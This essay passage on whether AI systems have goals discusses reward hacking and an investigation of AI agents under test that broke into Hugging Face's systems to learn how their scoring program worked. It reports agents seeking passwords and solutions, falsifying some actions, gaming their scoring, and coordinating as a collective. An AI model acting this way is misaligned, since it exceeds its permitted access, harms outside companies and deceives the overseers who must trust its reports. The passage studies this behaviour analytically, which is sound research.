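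Kiefer and Hoel agree that a coarse level can be much less noisy than the level below. Hoel treats this as a sign that causation is stronger at the coarse level, whereas Kiefer treats the suppression of noise as the reason nothing at that level wants anything. Brains don't clearly support either side, because they suppress noise too. A neuron that fires when at least six of its ten inputs do filters out small fluctuations, much like a logic gate.

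A developer could also choose each of the assistant's words using numbers from a device that measures the random motion of electrons. The fluctuations would then affect the assistant's behaviour, but it is hard to believe that this would give it desires. Kiefer could reply that the system would still treat the fluctuations as noise and not build its behaviour out of them. The argument depends on this reply, which requires a way to measure the difference between treating fluctuations as noise and building behaviour out of them.

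Kiefer cites reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, as evidence that something is missing. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess might avoid looking at messy rooms. But it would presumably look again if the reward depended on what it had cleaned up. By the adaptation test, this is good evidence that the robot has a goal, though not the one its designers wanted. The example better supports the claim that the robot isn't aiming for clean rooms than the claim that it has no aims at all.

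### Attributing a motive from records

People investigating what an AI system has done can't wait until these disputes are settled. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes an account of why the agents did it.

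They had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one run of a model, and over 70,000 messages and files that the runs had exchanged. The transcripts included chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it acts. The investigators had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive they found:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
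| Information about the program that would score their task, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring because the chance arose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives. The AI systems chose understanding the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. METR concluded that the agents seemed to act mainly to learn how the scoring worked, but warned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

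The agents' motives make sense only in light of a false belief. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check. Someone who knew only that the agents wanted a high score would have expected them to submit the answers and stop. As the intentional stance requires, the investigators had to work out what the agents believed as well as what they wanted. Reading the agents' chains of thought made this much easier.

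Those chains of thought are still only words that the policy produced, and the activations behind them may have depended on something the words leave out. The labels are also uncertain, because the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully and the AI systems that did most of the analysis made errors that nobody noticed for some time. These systems used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had falsified, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, and the agents didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought.

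The records also cover only one course of events. On Ward and colleagues' definition, METR's conclusion implies that many of the agents would have had no reason to join if they had already been told how the scoring worked. The investigators couldn't test this on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The closest thing to a test happened by chance, when one coordinating agent hoped that the break-in would lead to the programs used in its task. After other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as would be expected if that hope was its reason for taking part. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

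### One copy or the whole group?

METR uses "agent" for a single run, with its own task, transcript and budget. About 95% of these agents were copies of one model, so they had the same weights. They differed in their tasks, the text they had read and the random choice of words. About 1,200 runs exchanged messages, but they would count as only two agents if an agent were a set of weights.

The copies treated one another as separate. Two with the same task used different names, and one passed its notes to the other because the second had a larger budget. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. The investigators could trace almost any message to one run, and a name usually referred to the same run throughout.

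Other evidence favours treating the group as an agent. Some copies ran experiments to get results that would help the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. One wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." The group could also replace a missing member. When the copy responsible for a shared file stopped responding, another waited, announced that it would take over and restored the file. Such corrections would let the group pursue a shared goal reliably even when individual copies fail.

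The correction didn't always work. One copy gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and some copies ignored requests to wait. Another abandoned an experiment that might have helped the group, because running it could have spoiled that copy's own result. This choice suggests that the group wasn't the only agent, though the sacrifices are hard to explain if each copy cared only about its own score.

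As with the actor and the critic, both descriptions can be accurate. To explain why one copy gave up its experiment, we need to know its task and what it believed about its chances. Hundreds of copies with different tasks also worked on the same problem, which is simpler to explain by what the group was trying to find out. The group-level description leaves out the disagreements, but a reader could recover them from the individual transcripts.

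Neither description explains why the copies were willing to help one another. A researcher told the investigators that the models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this, but METR's investigation did not cover that question. If training rewarded cooperation in earlier tasks, that may be why the copies helped, even though some of them lost their own chance of success by doing so this time.
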